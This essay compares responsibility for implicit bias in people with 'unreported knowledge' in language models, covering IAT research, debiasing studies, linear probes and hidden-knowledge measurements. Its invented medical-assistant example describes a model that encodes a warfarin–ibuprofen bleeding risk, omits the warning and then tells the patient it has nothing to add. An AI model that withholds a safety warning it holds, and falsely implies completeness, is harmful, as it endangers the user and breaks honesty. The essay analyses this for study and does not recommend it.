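# Responsibility for implicit bias and for what AI models know but cannot report

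## Implicit bias in people and unreported knowledge in models

Implicit bias is an automatic association between a social group and a trait or evaluation, such as between "women" and "family", that can influence a person's judgement without their noticing. Philosophers disagree about whether people are responsible for these biases. People rarely choose them, often disavow them and cannot reliably find them by looking inward, but they can take steps against a bias they suspect.

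A similar question arises for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Researchers can sometimes recover information from a model's inner workings that the model does not state when asked. This information is called unreported knowledge here. "Knowledge" means only that a suitable test can recover the information, not that the model consciously understands it. Whether the arguments about people also apply to models, and to the people who build them, depends on how similar the two cases are and on what "responsible" means.

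### Professor P

The best-known tool for detecting implicit bias is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015), Michael Brownstein describes a version about gender and careers. A word appears in the middle of the screen, with two category labels in each top corner, and the test-taker presses a left or right key to sort the word as fast as possible. If the left corner reads "Female or Family" and the right corner reads "Male or Career", the name "Michelle" belongs on the left. In another block of trials, the left corner reads "Male or Family" and the right corner reads "Female or Career", so "Michelle" belongs on the right. Most people are slower and make more mistakes when "Female" shares a key with "Career". The score compares speed and errors under the two arrangements.

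The test contains no questions about people's views on women and work. Brownstein cites a review of more than 700,000 people who took a version about race. Over 70% of the white participants more easily paired black faces with negative words and white faces with positive ones than the reverse. Scores on such tests correlate only weakly with people's reported attitudes (around 0.2 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and researchers still disagree about how well the scores predict behaviour.

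*Responsibility for implicit bias* (Holroyd, Scaife and Stafford, 2017), a survey of the philosophical debate, illustrates the problem with a fictional academic, Professor P. She takes part in anti-racist and feminist activities, believes her students deserve equal consideration, and thinks she gives it. Since she sees no reason for concern, she has not reflected much on her behaviour. But she associates white people with intellect and has negative associations with black people. When black and white students hand in equally good work, her evaluations of the black students are slightly less glowing, and she is a little less warm and patient with them in person. Her colleagues behave in much the same way, and over time fewer black students reach the top of their classes or go on to further study.

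Holroyd and her co-authors based this portrait on separate experimental findings and present Professor P as typical. They also point out that it can be hard to establish that bias affected any one case. A single mark might be low for many reasons, so the bias shows more clearly in a pattern of marks.

### The medical assistant

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them using the surrounding text. The list that the model computes at a given layer is called a hidden state, and it can contain thousands of unlabeled numbers. The model uses the final layer's list to score every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A user sees only the selected tokens.

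A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from hidden states. To build a probe for dangerous drug combinations, they might write a few thousand sentences about pairs of drugs, some dangerous and some safe, run the model on each sentence, and save the hidden state at one layer. The model itself stays fixed throughout. The simplest kind of probe learns one weight for each number in the hidden state. If *h* is the hidden state, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe computes

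$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where *w · h* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The output *p* always lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* comes out near 1 for the dangerous pairs and near 0 for the safe ones. If the probe also does well on pairs that were not in its training set, the hidden states carry information about the danger. It does not follow that the model uses that information when it writes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) examines probes of this kind as a way to flag incorrect answers to medical questions.

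In an invented example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a medical assistant built on a language model whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A correct answer would warn him that taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding. As the model processes his question, a probe that the developer trained on other drug pairs gives a reading of 0.97 for "dangerous combination". The assistant states the usual dose and suggests taking the tablets with food, but omits the warning. When the man asks whether there is anything else he should know, the assistant replies that it has nothing to add. He never sees the probe reading. In this example, the reading is accurate and nobody instructed the assistant to leave out warnings.

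*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports something like this in a real system. In its study of clinical triage, a model's internal representations were nearly perfect, but its answers caught only 45% of the cases they should have caught.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) presents evidence that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is in the scores that a model computes for its possible next tokens. A developer could find that knowledge without a probe, although it is hidden from a patient who reads the answer.

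It is also unclear whether the assistant's last reply is a lie. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes to be true). The reply "Nothing to add" is untruthful, but it is dishonest only if the information in the hidden state counts as one of the assistant's beliefs, and a probe reading alone is not enough to establish that.

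### What one might be responsible for

Holroyd's solo 2012 paper *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, which shares its title with the later survey, distinguishes three things a person might be blameworthy for: having a bias, being influenced by it, and how they respond to knowing that they probably have it. She writes only about people. The right-hand column below extends her distinction to the invented case.

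| | Professor P | The medical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Having the state | She associates white people with intellect | Its hidden states carry the information that the combination is dangerous |
| Being influenced by it | She evaluates equally good work by black students less warmly | It omits the warning and says it has nothing to add |
| Responding to the knowledge that one probably has it | She learns of the research on bias, and does or does not start marking without names | It has evidence that models like it omit things that probes detect, and does or does not check its answers |

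The distinction matters because a person can be to blame for one of these things and not for another. The philosopher Jennifer Saul, whom Holroyd quotes, holds that nobody should be blamed for a bias they are completely unaware of and that results solely from living in a sexist culture. But Saul adds that people may be blamed if they learn that they are likely to be biased and do nothing about it. Holroyd's reply concerns the middle row. Even if Professor P is not to blame for having the association, she might still be to blame for letting it affect her marking.

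The rows do not fit the assistant equally well. Professor P would be a better teacher without her associations, but a medical assistant would be worse without its information about warfarin. Her bias does harm by affecting the mark, while the harm in the assistant's case comes from information that fails to affect the answer. "Influence" is therefore a strained word for the omission, and a closer human parallel might be a doctor who knows about the interaction but does not think of it while writing the prescription. Professor P can also read about implicit bias herself, whereas a probe reading goes to the developer and reaches the model only if someone puts it into the model's training or instructions.

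### What "responsible" can mean

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish, but it settles little about moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that a young child can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. If the man with the sore knee starts to bleed, the assistant's answer is among the causes, but four moral questions remain open.

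An act or state is attributable to an agent if it reflects well or badly on her. Someone who calls Professor P's marking racist, and counts that against her character, attributes the marking to her in this sense. An agent is blameworthy if she deserves blame for what she did or failed to do. The two are distinct, and Holroyd and her co-authors observe that one can judge a person to be cruel or racist without taking a stance on whether this is her fault.

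An agent is answerable if others may rightly demand a response from it, such as an explanation, an apology or a remedy. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly. David Shoemaker ties answerability to an agent's evaluative judgements, and on a narrow reading an answerable agent must be able to give the reasons for what it did. Professor P would not be answerable on that reading, because she does not know why she gave the essay a low mark. Her student could still fairly ask her to reread it, so she is answerable in the broad sense.

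Remedial responsibility is a forward-looking duty to put something right, whether or not one is to blame. In *Three Studies That No Moral Philosopher Should Ignore*, Zheng argues that the question to ask about implicitly biased actions is who has this duty. We can assign Professor P a share of the burden of compensating students and changing marking policies without deciding whether the bias was attributable to her.

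Zheng calls this duty "accountability", which can be confusing because Gary Watson, whose contrast between attributability and accountability shaped the wider literature, uses the word for something close to blame: making demands on people and responding adversely when they fail to comply. "Accountable but not blameworthy" therefore describes a common situation in Zheng's sense of the word but sounds nearly contradictory in Watson's.

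All four questions apply to the omitted warning: whether the omission reflects badly on the model, whether the model deserves blame for it, whether the patient may demand a response from the model, and whether the model owes him a remedy. The answers may be different for the developer.

### Awareness and control

Much of the dispute about people concerns what they could have known and what they could have done. Holroyd and her co-authors set out three ways in which Professor P might be aware of her bias. She would have introspective awareness if she could find the association by looking inward. She would have inferential awareness if she read the research and concluded that she, like most people, was probably biased. She would have observational awareness if she noticed the bias in her own behaviour, for instance by going through three years of marks and seeing a pattern. Holroyd (2014),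 in *Bias, Awareness and Imperfect Cognitions*, argues that people can and should have observational awareness even if they cannot detect the bias by introspection. The boundary between the kinds is open to dispute. *A Patchier Picture Still* discusses an experiment in which people predicted features of their IAT results before taking the test, when they had no test behaviour to observe.

Each kind of awareness has a possible counterpart in a model, though this extends Holroyd's scheme. The assistant would have something like introspective awareness if its reports about its hidden states were accurate because of those states, and not because of a lucky guess. It could gain inferential awareness by drawing conclusions about itself from published research on how models omit information. It could gain observational awareness if someone gave it a record of its past answers and it identified the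 missing warnings.

Direct control is the ability to change a state or its effect at will, at the moment of acting. Professor P has little of it, because she cannot simply decide that her associations will not affect her, and trying to suppress a bias tends to make it return more strongly. Indirect control works through earlier steps, habits, tools or surroundings. Holroyd compares it to speaking a second language or playing the piano well, which people can learn to do over time but nobody can do just by deciding to. Professor P can exercise indirect control by covering the names on the essays, or by agreeing on a checklist of criteria before she starts marking.

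It is unclear what "at will" would mean for a language model. Indirect control is easier to picture. The developer could retrain the model, instruct it to check every drug pair against a reference list, or set an alarm for high probe readings. The assistant might take some of these steps itself if it had access to the list. But most of them depend on the developer, whereas Professor P can cover the names on her own.

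### The argument from analogy

The case for treating models like people can now be put as an argument with six steps.

1. Introspection does not reliably reveal implicit biases to people, or unreported knowledge to models.
2. Outside tests can detect both.
3. Indirect means can manage both, or at least their effects.
4. People are responsible for states that are hidden, detectable and manageable in these ways, or for what they do under the influence of such states.
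5. No other difference between people and models affects whether they are responsible.
6. Therefore models are responsible for their unreported knowledge, or for what they do under its influence.

Philosophers have written little about this exact analogy. The closest published work, Vallor and Vierkant's *Find the Gap* (2024), compares gaps in human self-knowledge and control, including implicit bias, with the opacity of AI systems. The six steps are reconstructed from the two separate literatures, and none of the philosophers above defends them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) already applies the term "implicit bias" to a bias that a model encodes internally but does not directly express in its ordinary outputs. That definition concerns where a bias is found and does not address responsibility.

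The argument works only if "responsible" has the same sense in steps 4 and 6. Someone who accepts step 4 because Professor P should re-mark the essays has accepted remedial responsibility, and cannot conclude from this that a model deserves blame. What people and models are said to be responsible for must also stay the same. A case for holding people responsible for how they respond to evidence of bias does not support the claim that a model is responsible for merely having a certain hidden state.

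Step 1 is easy to overstate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicit Bias*, Brownstein warns against confusing a test that does not rely on introspection with a state that introspection cannot reach. The IAT bypasses self-report, but that does not prove self-report would have failed. The same caution applies to probes. A reading of 0.97 shows that information is present, but only the assistant's replies show that it went unreported, and those replies are weak evidence that the assistant could not report it.

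Philosophers of implicit bias disagree about step 4, and there may be no single answer. Holroyd and Sweetman argue in *The Heterogeneity of Implicit Biases* that biases differ in content and in how they work, so people could be responsible for some and not for others. Another question is where such responsibility would stop. Klijnman (2025), in *Maintaining Reprehensibility for Epistemic Vice*, discusses Heather Battaly's objection that some theories may have to hold people as responsible for cognitive defects as for implicit bias. This objection matters for the medical assistant because an omitted warning looks at least as much like a defect as like a prejudice.

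The argument depends most on step 5, which has the least support. Vallor and Vierkant hold that present-day machines lack capacities that moral agency requires, including moral awareness, understanding and deliberation. If they are right, the conclusion about models does not follow even if the first four steps are true. A reader who accepts step 5 but finds the conclusion absurd can also reason in the opposite direction. If a model is not responsible for what its hidden states carry, and people resemble models in every relevant respect, then Professor P may not be responsible for her bias either.

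## Experiments on whether people can know and manage their implicit biases

According to the first three steps of the argument from analogy, people cannot reliably find their implicit biases by introspection, but they can detect them with outside tests and manage them by indirect means. Psychologists have run experiments on each of these claims. They still disagree about how well people can detect their biases by introspection, and the evidence that people can manage them is weaker than some early studies suggested.

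### Noticing a biased response

People sometimes notice a bias while taking a test for it. In a 2001 study by the psychologist Margo Monteith and her colleagues, which Holroyd describes in her 2012 paper, 64% of participants noticed that their responses on a race IAT were skewed. Of those, 37% attributed the skew to negative attitudes they supposed they had. So only about a quarter of all participants noticed the skew and took it as a sign of their own bias. A person can feel that one arrangement of the keys is harder and blame the order of the tasks instead.

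An earlier study by Monteith and Corrine Voils (1998) asked people how they should act in various situations and how they would act. Among participants low in prejudice, those who reported larger gaps between their two answers also showed more bias on indirect tests. But few people reported a small gap, and those who did still showed some bias. Monteith's team likewise found no convincing evidence that people who thought their responses were unbiased were right. Professor P's suspicion that she marks unfairly would therefore be better evidence than her confidence that she marks fairly. Holroyd cautions that these results come from artificial laboratory tasks and may not apply in a setting like a professor's office.

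### Predicting one's own scores

Adam Hahn and his colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their results on five IATs before taking them. Three of the tests compared white people with black, Latino or Asian people, one compared ordinary people with celebrities, and one compared adults with children. Participants looked at pictures from each test and predicted, on a seven-point scale, which group they would respond to more positively and by how much. The researchers then correlated each person's five predictions with their five scores. The median correlation was around 0.65, as Gawronski (2019) reports in *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*. Accuracy was high whether or not people had taken an IAT before, and regardless of how much the researchers told them about the test.

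That figure measures how well people know the relative sizes of their own biases. Someone who predicts a slight bias against black people and none against celebrities can do well even if her bias against black people is strong, as long as it is the larger of the two. People are much worse at judging how biased they are compared with others. *Awareness and Calibration* (Goedderz and Hahn, 2024) pooled data from 359 participants in Germany who had predicted their biases on the same five pairs of groups. The median within-person correlation was again 0.65, but the average correlation across people was only 0.21. Participants rarely chose any label stronger than "slightly more positive" for a social group, even when their IAT scores were large.

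Many visitors to Project Implicit, a website that offers the Implicit Association Test to the public, are surprised by their results. Some researchers took this surprise as proof that the biases were unconscious. Gawronski points out that the website's labels are conventions, so a visitor may know that she reacts more warmly to white faces and still be surprised that the website calls this a strong preference.

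People might also make good predictions from general knowledge, since anyone who has followed public debates about prejudice could guess that most white people will favor white faces on such a test. Goedderz and Hahn checked this by pairing each participant with a randomly chosen stranger from the same sample and using both people's predictions to estimate the participant's scores. The participant's own predictions had a weight of 0.43 and the stranger's 0.22. Shared knowledge helped people predict their scores, but they also knew something about themselves that the stranger did not.

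The researchers then repeated the procedure with a subject where tastes differ more. They asked 105 people at the University of Cologne to predict their scores on IATs that compared plain bread with croissants, cake and other baked goods. The median within-person correlation between predictions and scores was 0.59. The stranger's predictions were now almost useless, with a weight of 0.06 compared with 0.39 for the participant's own.

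Gut feelings about a group cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) had 86 people predict their scores on five IATs about gender stereotypes, such as whether they associated men with mathematics and women with language. Liking women more than men would help little with this task, yet the average correlation between predictions and scores was 0.63. The researchers suggest that people may judge how easily an association comes to mind, for example whether it is easier to picture a male mathematician than a female one.

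*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combines 17 exact replications of the 2014 study, all of which Hahn ran or closely supervised. Participants predicted their patterns accurately in every one, with an average correlation of 0.56. The average was 0.61 in the laboratory but 0.37 online, and 0.60 among students but 0.36 among the general public. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the finding to other implicit measures and other ways of predicting.

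### Introspection or inference

A person can predict her own scores on implicit attitude tests better than a stranger can, even without introspecting on her implicit attitudes. Unlike the stranger, she knows how much she likes croissants, and she could start from that conscious preference and adjust it for what she knows about such tests. To find out whether people do this, researchers need cases in which conscious and implicit attitudes point in opposite directions.

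*Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* (Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, 2024) reports four studies with 4,448 participants. The researchers introduced participants to unfamiliar targets and shifted their explicit attitudes one way and their implicit attitudes the other. Participants' predictions of their implicit attitudes were either unrelated to the actual attitudes or accurate only for those whose explicit and implicit attitudes happened to agree. The researchers conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that successful predictions probably come from inference.

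*Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, a preprint, takes the same approach in eight experiments with 6,794 participants. The accuracy of their predictions ranged from low to non-existent, and they often expected their implicit evaluations to move in the opposite direction from the actual change. An earlier version, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, reports that the association between individuals' predictions and their results was 0.35 among participants whose implicit and explicit evaluations agreed and 0.06 among those whose evaluations disagreed.

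*The Explicit Anchor* reports three experiments with 3,182 participants, who formed attitudes toward made-up words. When their explicit and implicit evaluations differed, participants' accuracy about their implicit evaluations fell below chance. Guessing would have produced chance accuracy, so participants must have followed a misleading cue, which was likely their explicit evaluation.

These experiments separate introspection from inference better than the earlier ones. But they test attitudes that are minutes old, while most people have had racial and gender associations for decades. Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, found some evidence that repetition matters. They showed 204 people an unfamiliar stimulus either 0 or 30 times, too briefly for anyone to see it consciously. Only those with 30 exposures accurately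 predicted their implicit evaluations of it. But repeated exposure may also have made them consciously like the stimulus more, in which case they could have inferred their implicit evaluations from that feeling.

The study of baked goods also challenges the idea that people simply report their conscious attitudes when they predict their IAT scores. Explicit liking predicted the scores on its own, but added almost nothing once the researchers took the participants' predictions into account, so the predictions contained information that the ratings of liking did not. Defenders of inference can explain this by saying that people adjusted their ratings using other knowledge, and Hahn's group by saying that people felt the reaction itself. No experiment has yet settled which explanation is right for long-standing social biases.

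Even if people can tell that they have an association, they may not notice its effects. Gawronski distinguishes awareness of an attitude's content, its source and its impact. Professor P might know that black faces make her slightly uneasy (content), but not where the unease came from (source) or that it lowered a mark (impact). In 2019 he found no evidence that people are unaware of the content, although the newer experiments provide some. People are sometimes unaware of the source, but this is equally true of attitudes they report freely.

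Psychologists have studied people's awareness of the impact of their implicit biases least, though impact matters most for Professor P's students. In a 2003 study by Gawronski and colleagues, participants with stronger implicit bias read ambiguous behavior by a member of another group more negatively, even if they were highly motivated to avoid prejudice. Their explicit attitudes were not related to how they read the behavior. But the implicit measure used faces, while the explicit one asked about cultural differences and relations between groups, so this mismatch may explain the result, rather than a lack of awareness. Gawronski says that no other study with a suitable design has directly tested whether people are unaware of impact. Greenwald and Lai make the claim cautiously in *Implicit Social Cognition* (2020), writing that attitudes of which people "may lack awareness" guide their judgments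 and behavior.

### What a test score predicts

The second step of the argument assumes that outside tests detect a real bias, but an IAT score is a noisy measure of bias. In the German studies above, the internal consistency of the tests (how well different trials in one sitting agree, with 1 being perfect) ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. Gawronski adds that implicit bias scores are less stable over time than self-reports and depend heavily on context. In an experiment by Brian Lowery and colleagues (2001), for example, people showed less race bias on the IAT when the experimenter in the room was black rather than white.

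Four meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, found average correlations of 0.12 to 0.28 between implicit measures and behavior. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for roughly 1% to 8% of the differences in behavior. Critics see this as a sign that the measures are fundamentally flawed. Defenders reply that small effects can matter across a whole society because, for example, slightly lower marks from many professors add up even when nobody can predict which professors will give them.

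Gawronski also argues that averages hide large differences between studies. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), one of the four meta-analyses, covers 217 research reports and 36,071 participants. The average correlation between test scores and behavior was 0.37 when the test closely matched the behavior and 0.02 when it did not. For Professor P, a test of whether she associates white people with intellect would match her marking more closely than a test of whether she prefers white faces.

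Many theories also hold that implicit measures should be better at predicting spontaneous behavior, such as eye contact, and explicit measures better at predicting deliberate choices. Studies that compare the two kinds of behavior directly tend to find this pattern, but comparisons between different studies do not. Gawronski suggests that those comparisons may miss the pattern because researchers often measure spontaneous behavior with a single, unreliable item, though he acknowledges that the theories may be wrong.

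The choice of test also matters. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) compared four tests using more than 100,000 participants and 250 outcomes. The best predictor was the single-category IAT, which measures associations with one group at a time instead of contrasting two. However, the outcomes were mostly self-reported, and the researchers note as a limitation that this could hide the tests' value for predicting more automatic behavior.

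In 2026, Axt, Connor and colleagues published *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, a joint study by supporters and critics of these tests. The team included Hahn and two long-standing critics of implicit bias research, Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock. White Americans took four indirect tests, answered questions about their racial attitudes and completed laboratory tasks that measured discrimination. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the attitudes behind the noisy scores. In that model, implicit and explicit attitudes correlated at 0.41, and the implicit attitude had an effect of about 0.16 on discriminatory behavior. The researchers said the results could be seen as encouraging for indirect measures.

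Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a post on a blog critical of the IAT, disputes this reading. Two of the four tests contributed little to the model's implicit factor, so the factor mostly reflects the standard IAT and the single-category IAT. These two are nearly the same task, so people who are good at one for reasons unrelated to race will tend to be good at the other. In the published model, the attitude is assumed to be the only thing they share. Under a different assumption, the post estimates the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes at 0.74, with a margin of error from 0.56 to 0.92.

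If the higher estimate is right, implicit bias is much closer to what people report about themselves, and there is less hidden bias to explain. The two would still not be identical, because the estimate is below 1.

Feraco, in *On the predictive power of implicit measures*, reanalyzed the joint study's data and warns that the IAT can seem to add information that self-reports lack when it doesn't. An IAT can improve a prediction simply because it is a second noisy measure of the same attitude. In the same way, two unreliable thermometers in a room will predict its temperature better than one, although neither measures anything that the other does not.

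### Suppressing a bias and planning around it

People can suppress a bias for a short time. In one of Monteith's experiments, participants told not to display sexism or racism gave less biased responses on implicit tests. But the bias tends to rebound once people stop trying to suppress it. One explanation is that people trying not to think of a stereotype have to keep checking for it, which makes it come to mind more easily later. Holroyd therefore regards suppression as a risky strategy for someone who cares about being fair.

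A more promising method is the implementation intention, a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that". Thomas Webb, Paschal Sheeran and John Pepper (2010) used an IAT that measured associations between Muslims and terrorism. Some participants planned to respond especially fast to Muslim names and words about peace whenever the two shared a side of the screen. They then paired Muslims with peace about as quickly as they paired Scottish people with peace, so the plan removed nearly all of the measured bias.

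Holroyd doubts that this result applies directly outside the laboratory, because fairness rarely requires fast responses. In another experiment, which used a plan closer to everyday life, participants who planned to show warmth at the first opportunity sat nearer to a member of a stigmatized group. People can also fake their responses on the IAT, as *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* notes, so a better score may mean that someone has learned to handle the test and not that she will treat anyone differently.

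### Commitments that work without effort

Some people seem to control their biases without trying to. Patricia Devine and her colleagues (2002) asked participants why they wanted to avoid prejudice. Those who cared about avoiding prejudice for its own sake showed less implicit race bias than those who also worried about what others would think. In at least one of the studies, this difference remained even when participants had to do a demanding mental task at the same time, which made deliberate control difficult. The researchers suggest that a sincere commitment may weaken biased associations or automatically stop them from affecting responses.

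Devine's team did not assign people their commitments, so the results don't show whether the commitment reduces the bias. People with weaker biases might find it easier to care about fairness for its own sake, or a person's upbringing might produce both the commitment and the weaker bias.

Gordon Moskowitz and Peizhong Li (2011) came closer to testing the cause. They asked people who already had the goal of treating others fairly to recall a time when they had failed at it or a time when they had succeeded. Recalling a failure made the goal active again, and these participants showed less bias. Those who recalled a success showed more, apparently because they felt they had met the goal and it stopped guiding their responses. If the effect holds in ordinary life, Professor P's satisfaction with her own record could make her marking more biased. Holroyd takes these findings as evidence that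 people have some indirect control even over biases they do not know about, and so may be to blame for the influence of those biases.

### How long the changes last

Calvin Lai and his colleagues (2014) compared 17 short interventions in a study with 17,021 participants. Eight of them, including implementation intentions and exposure to examples that contradict the stereotype, reduced implicit preference for white people over black people. Asking participants to consider egalitarian values or to take another person's perspective did not reduce it. This suggests that the right kind of commitment is hard to produce on demand. The result is consistent with Devine's findings, since reading about a value for a few minutes is different from having held it for years.

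Lai and his colleagues (2016) tested whether reductions in implicit bias last. In two studies with 6,321 participants, all nine interventions reduced implicit bias immediately, but none had an effect after a delay of several hours to several days.

Patrick Forscher and his colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants to see whether changing people's scores on implicit measures changes anything else. Most of the studies used a single short session. The scores usually moved by less than 0.3 standard deviations, changes in behavior were trivial, and the changes in scores did not explain them. Implicit associations may have little effect on behavior, or the changes in scores may have been too small and too brief to reveal an effect. *What we can (and can't) infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments* (Byrd 2019) distinguishes nine views of what implicit bias is and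 urges caution about drawing conclusions from such experiments, partly because their methods vary so much in quality.

A person can also block a bias's effect without changing the bias. Holroyd cites research in which people rated the same CV less favorably when it had a woman's name than when it had a man's. If the name causes the difference, covering the name should prevent it, whatever associations the reader has. Professor P can cover the names on essays, but she cannot cover a student's face during a conversation.

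### How far the description of people holds

People often know which of their implicit biases are larger, at least for familiar groups, so the claim that they "cannot introspect" on them is too strong. It is still unclear whether they feel this directly or work it out. They are bad at judging how strong their biases are compared with other people's, and they may also not notice when a bias affects a decision. A philosopher who excuses Professor P because she could not have known about her bias needs to say which of these things she could not have known.

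Implicit bias is easier to detect in groups than in individuals. A single IAT score is weak evidence of how a person will behave. A pattern across several years of marks is better evidence, but a department would still have to rule out other explanations for any gap in the marks.

People can manage some effects of their implicit bias, but researchers have not shown that a short exercise can produce a lasting change in the bias itself. The third step of the argument holds only because it allows for managing the effects alone. If Professor P takes an IAT and resolves to try harder, she probably has not done much for her students, and she would do more by covering their names.

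## Experiments on what models encode and what they can report

The first two steps of the argument from analogy claim that models, like people, carry some things that introspection does not reliably reveal but outside tests can detect. Researchers can check this more directly in a model than in a person because they can read every hidden state, change one and run the same question again. Their experiments show that "the model knows but does not say" covers several different situations, only some of which resemble implicit bias.

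### How a probe reads a hidden state

A linear probe turns a weighted total of the numbers in a hidden state, *z* = *w · h* + *b*, into a probability *p*. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe for dangerous drug pairs had weights *w* = (1.5, −1, 2) and constant *b* = −1. The total would be 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4, and *p*, the probability that the pair is dangerous, would be 0.98. For another drug pair with *h* = (0, 1, 0.5), the total would be −1 and *p* would be 0.27.

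Training a probe starts with arbitrary weights. Each labeled example has a penalty of −log *p* if the pair is dangerous and −log(1 − *p*) if it is safe, where *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that the pair is dangerous. The training program adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty. When *p* is 0.98, the penalty is about 0.02 if the pair is dangerous and about 4 if it is safe, so confident mistakes add heavily to the total. Researchers often train one probe per layer, choose the best layer using separate examples, and then test that probe on new examples.

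The weights also define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and *z* measures how far a state lies along it. Researchers can also move a hidden state along a direction while the model is running and see what changes.

Many studies report a probe's success as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

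### Measuring hidden knowledge

One omitted warning does not tell us how much more a model encodes than it expresses. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a way to measure the difference. For each factual question, they collect many possible answers, pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and count how often the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

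An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to its output tokens. An internal score can also use hidden states, and here it comes from a linear probe trained on other questions. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score produces a clearly higher *K* than any external score.

One real example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the model Gemma 2 usually answers "BMW".

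| Answer | Chance of writing it | Chance of "True" when asked to check it | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. In the first column of scores, "Volvo" outscores three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" outscores none, so *K* is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is true raises *K* to 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so its *K* is a perfect 8/8. But its highest reading is 0.465, so a probe with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every answer. A perfect *K* shows that the correct answers rank first, but it doesn't show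 that the model confidently believes Volvo makes the bus.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (numbers set during training), on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's *K* was higher than the best external score for every model and type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, where asking the model to check an answer recovered most of what the probe found.

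For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 attempts raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to those attempts wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%.

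The size of the gap depends on which external scores the researchers use. They tried three, and a better way of asking the model might shrink the gap.

### A badly set threshold

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses a simpler task to trace the cause of such a gap. The researchers gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half had been made invalid by a single edit, such as a negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe, tested on argument forms absent from its training set, had an AUC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of the problems correctly.

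This looks like knowledge that the model cannot reach. But the model's answer depends on a last step, in which it compares its score for YES with its score for NO:

$$m = s_{\text{YES}} - s_{\text{NO}}, \qquad \text{answer YES if } m > 0$$

The margin *m* was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887 without using a probe. But *m* was above zero for all 1,200 problems, so a cutoff of zero would classify every conclusion as valid.

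The researchers replaced the threshold of zero with a single value, about 2.9. They chose it using 29 forms of argument, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for each form. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mostly by shifting the margins so that they centered on zero. Neither remedy uses the hidden states, so the verdict must have nearly reached the output before the faulty threshold discarded it. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, did not have this fault and answered 93.2% of the problems correctly without help.

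The probe still ranked the conclusions slightly better than the margin did, by 0.076 AUC in the smallest model and 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters, so a little information did not reach the output.

A bad threshold cannot explain the results about the Volvo bus, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting the same number from all of them doesn't change their order. Recalling an obscure name is also a different task from choosing between YES and NO, so a model might lose a verdict at the last step but fail to retrieve a name for some other reason.

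### Information the model may not use

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. A radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child does not use information about her bones to say how old she is.

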